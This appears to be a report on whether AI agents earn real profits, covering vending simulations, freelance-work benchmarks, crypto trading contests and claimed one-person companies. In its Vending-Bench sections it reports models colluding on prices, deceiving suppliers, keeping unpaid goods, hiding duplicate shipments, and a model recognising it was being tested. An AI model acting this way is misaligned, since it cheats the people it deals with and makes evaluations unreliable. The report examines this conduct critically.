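Breaking even matters for an agent that buys advertisements, even when the sums are small, because below break-even, spending more increases the loss. Fable's businesses took in 41 cents for every dollar they spent, so at that rate, spending $100,000 would have lost about $59,000. At a 4% conversion rate, they would have taken in 96 cents per dollar and lost about $4,000.

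Just above break-even, the same arithmetic works in the agent's favour. Suppose an agent takes in $1.05 for every dollar it spends, including the model bill, and can spend the proceeds again every 77 hours. Its money grows by 5% each time:

$100,000 × 1.05^48 ≈ $1,040,000

Forty-eight rounds of 77 hours take about five months, which would meet even Suleyman's original limit of "a few months". The best reason to take Fable's result seriously is that an improvement from 41 cents to $1.05 would turn a steady loss into rapid growth, and such an improvement looks modest compared with what models have achieved on other tasks.

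The difficulty is finding enough to spend the money on. Fable's businesses spent an average of $342 each. At that size, an agent would need about 290 businesses to use $100,000 in the first round and about 2,900 to use nearly $1 million in the last. It could try to make each business larger, but the number of people who search for same-day funeral programmes in any three days is limited. To get more of their clicks, the agent would have to outbid other advertisers, and the extra cost could easily use up a 5% margin.

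The agents in the test spent less than a quarter of their $15,000, and Astra spent only 9% of its share. Giving them $100,000 would not have helped unless they could also find many more products like the building-permit reports, that customers were already searching for and would pay $79 to get.

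## Benchmarks that put a price on the work

The agents in the real-money experiments had different customers, budgets and rules, so it is hard to compare their results or tell whether newer models do better. Benchmarks make this easier, because every model attempts the same task. Some simulate a business and use the agent's final bank balance as its score. Others give an agent projects that clients once paid people to do, and judges decide whether a client would accept the work.

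### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs has run vending machines in simulation as well as in offices. Its current simulation, which Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes, tests whether a model can manage a business coherently for a year. The agent starts with $500. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules, gives the main steps:

1. The agent searches for products online and negotiates with suppliers by email.
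2. It pays for an order and cannot take the payment back.
3. It puts the goods into storage, stocks the machine and sets prices.
4. The simulation works out the sales, which depend on price, day, season and weather.
5. The agent pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days.

Suppliers may ask unreasonable prices, advertise one deal and substitute a worse one, deliver late or go out of business. Customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the model can see only about 69,000 tokens of its history at a time, so it has to keep notes to recall months later which supplier cheated it.

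The score is the account balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs tested three more new models that month, with six runs each (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
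| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The $63,000 is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. If the estimate assumes knowledge of how the simulation works, a person new to it might also fall well short. Still, even the best model earns far less than the estimate, which seems to conflict with Andon Labs' remark that vending machines had become "too easy". Perhaps the company meant only that the best models can now run a machine without the business failing.

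Small differences in the table mean little. Opus 5's average has a margin of error of about $2,100 either way, so its $245 lead over Opus 4.7 could easily be luck.

All seven models ended with at least 18 times their starting money, but this is weak evidence of how they would do on Suleyman's test, because one machine could never make use of $100,000.

It is also unclear how much of the balance would remain after the cost of running the model. The summary of the rules mentions a charge of $100 per million output tokens (the text the model writes) and puts a run at 60 to 100 million of them, which would come to $6,000 to $10,000 a year. If the simulation doesn't deduct this charge, the balances greatly overstate profit after compute. Real prices are lower, but at the $40 per million given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the output alone would still cost $2,400 to $4,000.

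### Competing machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. In summer 2026, Andon Labs published a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models started coordinating prices when they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

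In the US, competitors who agree on a minimum price break the law even if one of them later breaks the agreement. An agent that made such an agreement while running real machines would therefore fail any version of Suleyman's test that requires the profit to be legal.

The three models in the September test did not collude, and competition reduced their income. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games with an average balance of $10,530, 27% less than it made alone. Grok 4.7 made 25% less and Opus 5.5 made 12% less. Four games are too few for precise estimates, but the drop illustrates why a good business idea earns less once other agents can pursue it too.

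Andon Labs reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed on. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Real suppliers would eventually notice and stop delivering, or sue, so some of the simulated profit comes from conduct that a real business could not sustain.

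### How well simulated profit predicts real profit

Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5.2 with both simulated and real money. It came 12th on Vending-Bench 2, the simulation, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Make Me a Million-Bench, which used real money, began two weeks later, and Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that led the simulation in September, sold nothing but lost the least money.

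Fable 5.2 did poorly in the simulation partly because it recognized that it was being tested. It recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). When a supplier collapsed or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Andon Labs adds that the model placed small orders without bulk discounts, paid 40% more for its goods and struggled with memory.

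The suspicion was partly correct, because the rules do include dishonest and failing suppliers. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz blames the instructions, which tell the agent that only its bank balance counts. Fable 5.2 had information that Andon Labs also reports misconduct publicly, which was some reason to doubt those instructions. Mowshowitz thinks that negotiation in the simulation must be odd if an agent can overpay by 40%, and that part of the test is working out how it is odd.

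A model that recognises the test could therefore score too low, because it is more cautious than it would be in a real shop, or too high, because it has information about how the simulation calculates demand. But Fable 5.2's tiny orders and poor memory would hurt a real shop as well.

The simulation also leaves out much of what makes a real business hard. Its customers come without advertising, whereas most of the online agents failed because hardly anyone saw their products. The daily fee is $2, compared with about $250 for rent at Luna's shop. Simulated profit should predict real profit best for a machine in a busy office with almost no rent, but Project Vend lost money at first even in that setting. A high balance is reasonable evidence that a model can keep track of stock, suppliers and prices for months, but weak evidence that it could start a profitable business.

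### Paid projects and human judges

Benchmarks of paid work use jobs that real clients wanted done. The title of an early example, SWE-Lancer (2025), asked whether language models could "earn $1 million from real-world freelance software engineering". The dollar figure came from the tasks' prices, and no client paid a model. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only programming, one of the things AI models do best.

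GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers tasks from many professions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that models were near human level on GDPval's writing, web search and administrative tasks by late 2025. But a professional's job consists of many such tasks, and a model that does each one well may still be unable to deliver a finished project. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 still had an edge over the newer Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a variant of the benchmark.

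The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. They collected 550 pieces of past work from 358 freelancers recruited on Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after removing unsuitable ones. Each project has a client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the version that a professional delivered. One brief is for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another is for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

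Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether it fulfils the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At launch the evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, and the researchers rechecked every success. These checks make the index more trustworthy than a bank balance in a simulation, at least for judging whether the work is good enough.

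The choice of projects both raises and lowers the score. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results, as improving a website's search ranking does. Agents would probably find much of this work difficult. But they also left out most commercial writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. An agent free to choose its work could specialise in writing, so its success rate might be higher than the index suggests.

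### From 2.5% to 41.3%

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. The failures were often obvious. Agents delivered corrupt files, childlike drawings and, in one case, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Most successes involved sound, images, reports or collecting data from websites.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Source |
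|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Some reports give Fable 5's success rate as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. Both percentages imply 35 successes. The later figure, 15.8%, fits 38 successes out of 240, so Fable 5 probably passed three of the remaining 22.

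Some of the improvement since launch comes from giving agents more time, higher spending limits and better tools. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project, and some worked in one-hour sessions by default. In the July tests, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours, a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

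The July setup also had a second agent review the work as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the reviewer approved it or the money ran out. The Center found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

The update gives no score for an older model in the new setup, so it is hard to say how much the setup contributed to Fable 5's result. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were tested under similar conditions in July and scored only 6.3% and 8.3%, so a better model probably explains a good part of the result, though Fable 5 also had the largest budget.

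#### Why an AI judge gave the wrong answer

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center tried to automate it. It built an AI judge that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted the judge until its results for four earlier models matched the combined human figure of 3.3%. Then they tried it on newer models:

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
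|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but overestimated the newer ones by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and AI agents are still weak at operating such software.

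An agent that works alone also needs to recognise its failures, so that it can hold them back and deliver only its good work. Without this ability, an agent with an automation rate of 15.8% will disappoint about five clients out of six.

#### How far to trust the 41.3%

Anthropic's table gives Fable 5.2 an automation rate of 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 21.3% for Opus 5.5. Independent confirmation would be valuable because Anthropic sells the model. In late July, Fable 5 ranked first on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but Fable 5.2 came out later, so that ranking can't be used to check Anthropic's figure. Anthropic describes the method in a separate technical document, and its product page omits who judged the work and how much the agent could spend.

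If Anthropic had used an AI judge as generous as the Center's, the true rate could be between 14% and 18%. This seems unlikely, because Fable 5.1's 17.9% is close to the 15.8% that human judges gave Fable 5, and dividing it by two or three would make the newer model much worse than its predecessor. But the Center's judge was accurate for older models and failed on new ones, so this comparison doesn't rule out the same problem.

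A plausible reason for the large jump is that the index contains many 3D, architecture and product design projects, and Fable 5.2 is much better at this kind of work than earlier models. According to Mowshowitz, it scored 83% with tools on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, up from 65% for the best earlier Claude model. He thinks the gain on the Remote Labor Index alone shows that the model can do work that AI previously could not.

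In *Import AI 464*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was already impressed by the July result and asked what will happen to online employment when the automation rate reaches 80%. He expects organisations with few or no people to take over parts of the economy, because AI systems are gaining useful abilities faster than people can find new work that they do better than AI. The speed of the improvement supports him. The 2.5% result was out of date within a year, so it is a poor reason to dismiss agents' ability to do freelance work. But the index tests agents only as workers with a finished brief, and an organisation without people would need agents that can also run the business.

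### What one attempt is worth

The projects on the index have prices, so one can estimate what an agent would earn if clients paid the full price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest:

expected income per attempt = automation rate × average price

The 240 projects are worth $143,991 in total, or about $600 each. For Fable 5, this gives:

0.158 × $600 ≈ $95

This is less than the $150 that the agent could spend on each project. At Fable 5.2's reported automation rate, expected income would be about $248 per project. If Fable 5.2 had the same $150 limit, it would have at least $98 left per attempt on average. An agent that spent the full $150 would break even at an automation rate of 25%.

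| Agent | Automation rate | Income per attempt at $600 | Income per attempt at $287 | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $15 | $7 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $18 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $24 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $45 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $248 | $118 | Not stated |

Treating the spending limit as the cost overstates it, because the Center chose limits that few projects would reach. If Fable 5 spent $80 on a typical project, it would make a profit of $15 per attempt instead of a loss.

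The $600 average, however, may overstate the income. Mazeika and colleagues report that the projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, which is the basis for the second income column. The other agents at launch also succeeded mostly on cheap projects. Across all six agents, the average completed project was worth about $231, close to the median price of $200. A few large projects raise the overall average. The most expensive cost $22,500, almost a sixth of the index's total value, yet an agent that failed only that project would still have an automation rate of 99.6%.

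At $287 per success, Fable 5.2 would earn $118 per attempt. If it spent a full $150 budget on each attempt, it would need an automation rate of 52% to break even.

The July results give some reason to expect newer agents to succeed on expensive projects too. The Center found that success rates on the index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas in programming, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. Longer projects generally cost more, so if length doesn't make them harder, the average success may now be worth considerably more than $287. The dollar value of Fable 5.2's successes would show whether it is more directly than its automation rate does.

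Even a very weak agent can look profitable in this kind of calculation. At launch, Manus completed $1,720 worth of work in 240 attempts, or about $7 per attempt. Across the agents tested, an AI deliverable cost an average of $2.34 to produce. By these figures, an agent that failed 97.5% of the time could earn three times its costs. A freelancer who failed that often could not make a living, because clients would leave bad reviews, demand refunds and stop offering work.

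A person could avoid much of this damage by checking the work before a client sees it. The evaluators at launch took 11.4 minutes on average, which at $30 an hour would cost less than $6, a small fraction of the price of a $600 project. A business that combines a strong agent with a human checker could therefore be profitable well before an agent is profitable alone. The agent would not be earning money on its own, though. The checker would also have a harder job than the evaluators, who could compare the work with a professional's finished version.

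Clients may not keep paying the old prices either. Mazeika and colleagues include a measure called autoflation, the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of getting all the projects done:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest acceptable method for each project ÷ total cost using people)

If an agent can make a $200 logo for $5, this measure counts the $195 difference as a saving for the client, while the income calculation counts it as profit for the agent. They can't both keep the full $195, and who gets it depends on whether the client could run the model directly.

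Even if clients paid $600 and Fable 5.2 kept $98 per attempt, it would need about 9,200 attempts to make a profit of $900,000, which is 38 times the number of projects in the index. About 3,800 clients would accept the work and 5,400 would reject it. The freelancers who supplied the projects had completed an average of 89 jobs on Upwork before the researchers hired them. A new agent would have to win thousands of clients without such a record, while more than half of them were unhappy with its work.

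## Reported windfalls from trading, tokens and one-person companies

The agents that ran online businesses with real money lost a few hundred dollars at a time. People who believe AI already earns large sums cite models that trade cryptocurrency, a chatbot that became a millionaire, and companies with hardly any staff.

### Six models with $10,000 each

In October 2025, the AI research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, nobody intervened in the trading. The company wanted to know whether a general model could trade systematically with minimal guidance and no special preparation.

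The contest, Alpha Arena, took place on an exchange called Hyperliquid. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Traders can use them to bet that the price will rise or fall, and can usually bet with borrowed money, which multiplies both gains and losses.

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the balances after 16 days, as Nof1's founder Jay Zhang posted them:

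| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300, a loss of about 30%. The true loss may be a little larger, because ForkLog notes that the contest's own website showed worse figures, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a 63% loss for GPT-5.

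The results changed quickly during the contest. DeepSeek was up more than $13,000 at one point but finished up only $489. In the mid-contest standings in Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, DeepSeek led with a gain of 46% and GPT-5 was last with a loss of 75%. From then until the end, DeepSeek lost about 28% of its money and GPT-5 gained about 65%, so GPT-5 would have beaten DeepSeek if the contest had started that day.

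An invented example shows how long a fair contest would have to last. Suppose a skilled trader gains 0.25% a day on average, and that luck typically moves each day's result by 5% in either direction. Daily gains add up in proportion to the number of days, but luck partly cancels out and grows only with the square root:

- After 16 days, skill has added 16 × 0.25% = 4%, and luck has typically moved the result by √16 × 5% = 20%.
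- After 1,600 days, skill has added 400%, and luck has typically moved the result by 200%.

If compounding is ignored, the trader would need more than four years for the expected gain from skill to be twice the typical effect of luck. If six traders with no skill traded independently with the same daily swings, it is more likely than not that at least one would be up 22% or more after 16 days. Qwen's win is therefore very weak evidence that it trades well.

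The losses don't prove that AI can't trade either. The models mostly bet on the same few coins over the same two weeks, so several could have lost money on one wrong guess about the market. Nof1 also chose to give them little guidance, and a firm that wanted to make money would build a more specialised system. But in perpetual futures, one trader's gain is another's loss and both pay fees, so anyone without an advantage over the other traders should expect to lose money slowly.

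A second round, season 1.5, ended in early December 2025. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes Zhang's announcement that the winner, a "mystery model", was xAI's Grok 4.20. It gained 12% on average and made money in all four competitions. GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third.

Grok had finished second to last and GPT-5 last a month earlier, so either their successors were much better at trading or much of the ranking is due to luck. The four wins came within about two weeks, and a single good guess about the market could have helped in all of them, so they are weaker evidence than they look. The model's identity was also secret during the contest, and xAI would have had little reason to reveal that it was Grok if it had lost badly.

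Two weeks of profit can't show that a model has a lasting advantage in trading, and professional firms with far more money are looking for the same advantage. If an agent did have one, trading would probably be its fastest way to $1 million. At 12% every two weeks, $100,000 would become $1 million in about 41 weeks. A trader also doesn't have to find customers, which was the main problem for the online businesses, and the market for the largest coins can easily absorb $1 million.

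Alpha Arena's figures are easier to check than those of most AI-run shops. Zhang says that anyone can verify all the trades and model outputs.

### Truth Terminal and its coin

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, set up in 2024 to post on X. That July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it a $50,000 grant in bitcoin after exchanging messages with it there.

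The chatbot Truth Terminal often posted about a crude joke religion. In October 2024, an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency based on the joke, called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. The chatbot promoted the coin, and people sent some to its wallet. Within weeks, the wallet's holdings were worth more than $1 million at market prices. In November, the total value of all GOAT coins passed $1 billion.

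The $1 billion was the coin's total market value, not money Truth Terminal had. That value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, including those not for sale. If most holders tried to sell at once, the price would collapse long before they received $1 billion. Selling the chatbot's own holdings would also push the price down, though on a smaller scale.

The chatbot's money came from a grant, from coins that strangers gave it, and from a rise in the price of those coins, not from sales to customers. GOAT has no earnings, so a holder can profit only if a later buyer pays more. The coin has since lost more than 90% of its peak value, and many of those later buyers must have lost money.

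Ayrey also played a large part, controlling the wallet and approving the chatbot's posts, and a stranger created the coin. Truth Terminal contributed the jokes, which attracted attention that was worth a lot of money for a while. This is closer to being a celebrity than to running a business. It is also hard to repeat, because much of the interest came from Truth Terminal being the first chatbot to get rich this way. People launched many imitations, and such coins usually become nearly worthless.

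### Base44

Base44 is a stronger case because a listed company paid cash for it. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, built Base44, a service that lets people make apps by describing them in ordinary language. In June 2025, about six months after he started, the website company Wix bought it for about $80 million and promised further payments if the service did well.

Base44 had eight employees when Shlomo sold it, although he was its sole owner and news reports often called it a one-person company. He was also already an experienced entrepreneur, having co-founded a data company, Explorium.

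Shlomo said Base44 made a profit of $189,000 in May 2025 after paying for the AI models behind the service. At that rate, it would make about $2.3 million a year. Wix paid roughly 35 times that for the company, clearly expecting it to grow.

AI wrote much of Base44's code and was also the product, since customers paid for apps that a model built. Shlomo made the business decisions. Base44 is therefore good evidence that a small team using AI can quickly build something valuable, but its price was $80 million, far short of $1 billion.

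### Who did the work at Medvi

Medvi, the weight-loss drug seller that Altman accepted as the winner of his bet, is much larger. It sells GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic and Wegovy. The Indian Express' *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a $1.8 billion*, a reprint of The New York Times' profile, reports that Matthew Gallagher started the company from his Los Angeles house in September 2024, spending $20,000 on software and the first month's marketing. Medvi got 300 customers in its first month and 1,000 more in its second.

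Gallagher used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other AI tools to write the software and the website, make pictures and videos for advertisements, and talk to customers. He also built agents that passed information between his software systems.

The customer service chatbot invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, and told people that Medvi sold hair-loss drugs when it did not. It transferred customers who wanted to talk to a person to Gallagher's own phone, which led to more than 1,000 calls. In March 2025, he changed something on the website and went for a hike. Orders stopped, and someone at an outside media agency noticed and phoned him. He ran home to fix it, and estimates that he lost about 200 customers.

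As Medvi grew, people replaced software in several jobs, contrary to what the headlines suggest. CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, which supplied the doctors and pharmacies, took over many of the customer calls. Gallagher replaced his AI accounting tools with an accounting firm and an online legal service with a law firm. He hired two engineers on contract and then his only employee, his brother Elliot, who filters his messages.

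Medvi's costs suggest how much work its headcount leaves out. *The One-Person Empire* (Frey, 2026) gives a net profit margin of 16.2%, which implies costs of about $336 million on 2025 sales of $401 million. Drugs and advertising must account for much of this. But if only a tenth paid for other people's work, at an assumed $100,000 per person, Medvi was paying for the equivalent of 336 full-time workers.

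Frey compares Medvi with its rival Hims & Hers, which has 2,442 employees. Hims had sales of $2.4 billion, or about $1 million per employee, while Medvi had sales of $200 million for each of the Gallaghers. The comparison is unfair to Hims, because Medvi's partners employ most of the people who do Medvi's work.

Medvi's profit margin, which Frey puts at nearly three times that of Hims, is a better argument for the company. Outsourcing alone can't explain the difference, because Medvi's profit is what remains after it pays its partners. AI may well have made Gallagher's operation cheaper to run. Another possible explanation is that Hims spends more on building a lasting brand and new services.

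### The $1.8 billion

The New York Times had access to Medvi's financial records to verify its revenue and profit. This is less than an audit, but it makes the 2025 figures far more credible than a founder's word alone. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, reports one marketing specialist's objection that the website seemed to have too few visitors for such sales. Outside estimates of web traffic are often rough, so the financial records are probably better evidence.

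The $1.8 billion for 2026 is much less certain. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* describes it as a run rate, meaning early sales extended to a whole year. Gallagher told the Times that Medvi was taking in more than $3 million a day, but $3 million a day comes to only $1.1 billion a year. Reaching $1.8 billion would take about $4.9 million a day, so the projection seems to depend on sales continuing to grow or already being well above the figure Gallagher gave.

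### Advertisements, regulators and lawsuits

Medvi's growth depended heavily on advertising, some of it false. Gallagher admitted that the first website used before-and-after photographs from around the web with the faces changed. On 3 April 2026, Buntz searched Meta's public ad library for Medvi and found more than 5,000 active ads, many under the names of apparently invented doctors, such as "Professor Albust Dongledore".

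Gallagher replied that perhaps 30% of the advertising came from affiliates, outside marketers who earn a commission for sending customers. He told Business Insider that Medvi required affiliates either to label actors and AI-generated doctors or not to use them. After the outlet asked its questions, the number of active advertisements fell to about 2,800.

It is unclear how many customers came because of the false advertisements. If many did, AI helped Medvi partly by making it easier to deceive people. An honest company using the same tools might have grown more slowly. Sales that depend on false medical claims would also fail any test that requires the money to be earned legally.

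The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also warned Medvi, in a letter of 20 February 2026, about a Medvi website that falsely implied that the company made its drugs and that the agency had approved them. Medvi's products are compounded drugs, meaning that a pharmacy mixes them and the FDA does not review their safety or effectiveness.

Gallagher says that the site belonged to an affiliate and that his company "has never received a letter from the FDA". This is hard to believe, because the letter is addressed to MEDVi, LLC, and Futurism found that the site had earlier listed Medvi's email address for inquiries. The site that Gallagher calls the real one showed the same Medvi-branded bottles at the time of the violations. When Futurism asked whether the company in the letter was his, Medvi did not answer.

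Medvi was not unusually dishonest for its market, since many of its competitors did similar things. On 3 March, the FDA announced 30 warning letters to companies that sell such drugs online, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports another 25 in June. The regulator could therefore take away much of this market.

US law generally forbids pharmacies to copy approved drugs except during shortages. The FDA declared an end to the shortages of the two main GLP-1 ingredients in December 2024 and February 2025. Many sellers then added an ingredient such as vitamin B12 and argued that the mixture was no longer a copy. In April 2026, the FDA said that the mixture might still be a copy unless a doctor documents why a particular patient needs the difference. The dispute continued in November, when supporters of compounding said that it lowered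 prices and helped patients who need an individual version, according to *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

Lawsuits could also cost Medvi a lot. A class action filed in March 2026 accuses it of benefiting from spam sent by affiliates. The plaintiffs ask for $1,000 per email and say the class has at least 100,000 members. At one email each, the claim would come to at least $100 million, more than Medvi's reported profit for 2025. No court has ruled on the accusations, and such cases often settle for much less.

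A second lawsuit, over tirzepatide tablets that the plaintiffs say don't work, targets OpenLoop and a pharmacy, not Medvi. The plaintiffs describe Medvi as one of at least a dozen nearly identical online shops that OpenLoop supplied. If so, Medvi could sell these drugs with hardly any staff largely because of OpenLoop, and anyone else could have done the same. Sales figures for the other shops would show whether Medvi owed its success to Gallagher's use of AI, his skill at marketing or his willingness to take legal risks.

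### How such claims spread

The Times wrote that Medvi was "technically not a one-person $1 billion company" and had no official valuation. But the headline called it a $1.8 billion company, and that was what spread. Less than three weeks later, Frey wrote, "The debate is over. The one-person unicorn is here." A unicorn is a private company worth at least $1 billion. Taken alone, the quote is misleading about both the number of people and the valuation, but in the same passage Frey mentions Gallagher's brother, who makes it a two-person company, and correctly gives the $1.8 billion as sales.

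Most viral claims have much less evidence behind them than Medvi's. In May 2026, for example, reports spread of large, unaudited earnings on subscription sites, where followers pay a creator every month. A creator's takings are revenue before the site's commission and any spending on advertising, refunds and people who answer subscribers' messages. Anyone who sells a course on how to do the same has a reason to leave out these costs, and people who tried and earned nothing rarely post about it.

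### Whether a one-person billion-dollar company exists

With a few weeks of 2026 left, none of the best-known candidates clearly meets Amodei's description.

| Company | Workers | Sales or profit | Valuation | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base44 | Founder and eight employees at the sale | $189,000 profit in May 2025 | About $80 million, plus possible later payments | Wrote code; built the customers' apps |
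| Medvi | Two, plus contractors, agencies and partner companies | $401 million in sales in 2025, about $65 million profit | None | Wrote code and advertisements; served customers |
| Ben Broca's start-up | One | On track for $10 million in sales in 2026 | Not public | Wrote code, answered email, signed up and served customers |

Medvi does not fulfil such forecasts, mainly because of its workers. If it reaches $1.8 billion in sales and keeps its margin, its 2026 profit will be about $290 million. A buyer who expected such profits to last would pay $1 billion, which is only three and a half times that amount. Medvi's legal problems are a good reason to doubt that the profits will last. Still, its size is no reason to dismiss it, since one man built it to $401 million in annual sales with hardly any staff of his own. Amodei said in May that two-person companies built with AI had already reached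 $1 billion, and he may have been thinking of Medvi.

Broca's company fits the "one person" part best. Hindustan Times' *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee* reports that he launched it in December 2025 to sell AI tools to entrepreneurs. By the following July, it had 10,000 paying customers and no employees, and AI tools even granted refunds. He has raised $30 million from investors, who usually get about 10% to 20% of a young company. At that share, his would be worth $150 million to $300 million, roughly in line with the several hundred million Amodei mentioned for a solo company.

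The company would need about ten times its current sales to reach the $100 million a year that could justify a $1 billion valuation. Its profits are also doubtful. Broca said he was losing money on many accounts because his customers' requests ran on Claude, and Anthropic charges by usage, so he switched to free open-source models from China. His customers pay about $1,000 a year on average, and they may leave if the cheaper models do worse work.

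Smaller solo businesses are becoming more common. The payments company Stripe counted thousands of solo operators with over $1 million in revenue, twice as many in 2025 as in 2023. The number with over $10 million nearly tripled. Hindustan Times reports that new business applications grew fastest in the information sector, where AI can do much of the programming, so AI probably explains part of the increase. But Stripe counts revenue, so some of these operators may be resellers who keep very little of it.

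The increase makes Amodei's forecast more plausible for later years, because more founders are trying and more of them are partly succeeding. An accelerator for solo founders received 4,500 applications for ten places in its latest round, nearly five times as many as when it launched the year before. Those founders also have to compete with people who have the same tools, which worries Troy Johnston, who runs a credit card app alone in Florida and makes about $3,000 a month in profit.

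## Why skill at tasks has not become profit

AI agents can write software, build websites and complete a growing share of freelance projects, but no well-documented agent-run business has yet shown a lasting profit after the cost of its model. Five obstacles help explain why. Better models would remove some of them, while others depend on laws, institutions such as banks, or what competitors do.

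### Finding customers

When anyone can make a product, the hard part is selling it. People have limited time to look at new products and little reason to trust an unknown seller, and an agent doesn't gain their attention or trust by writing better code.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools combined, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers saved 180% more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions for other people to use. The 30% figure excludes autonomous agents because they can't release software directly (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*).

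Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its apparent effect. The researchers checked this with GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features. Its buyers also became more active, but that increase soon disappeared, whereas the effect of the AI tools lasted at least 30 weeks.

The extra software attracted few extra users. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months was about the same in 2025 as in 2024. The share of new apps with at least ten ratings after three months fell from 21% to 14%. But if the number of new apps grew by more than half over the same period, more apps reached ten ratings than before.

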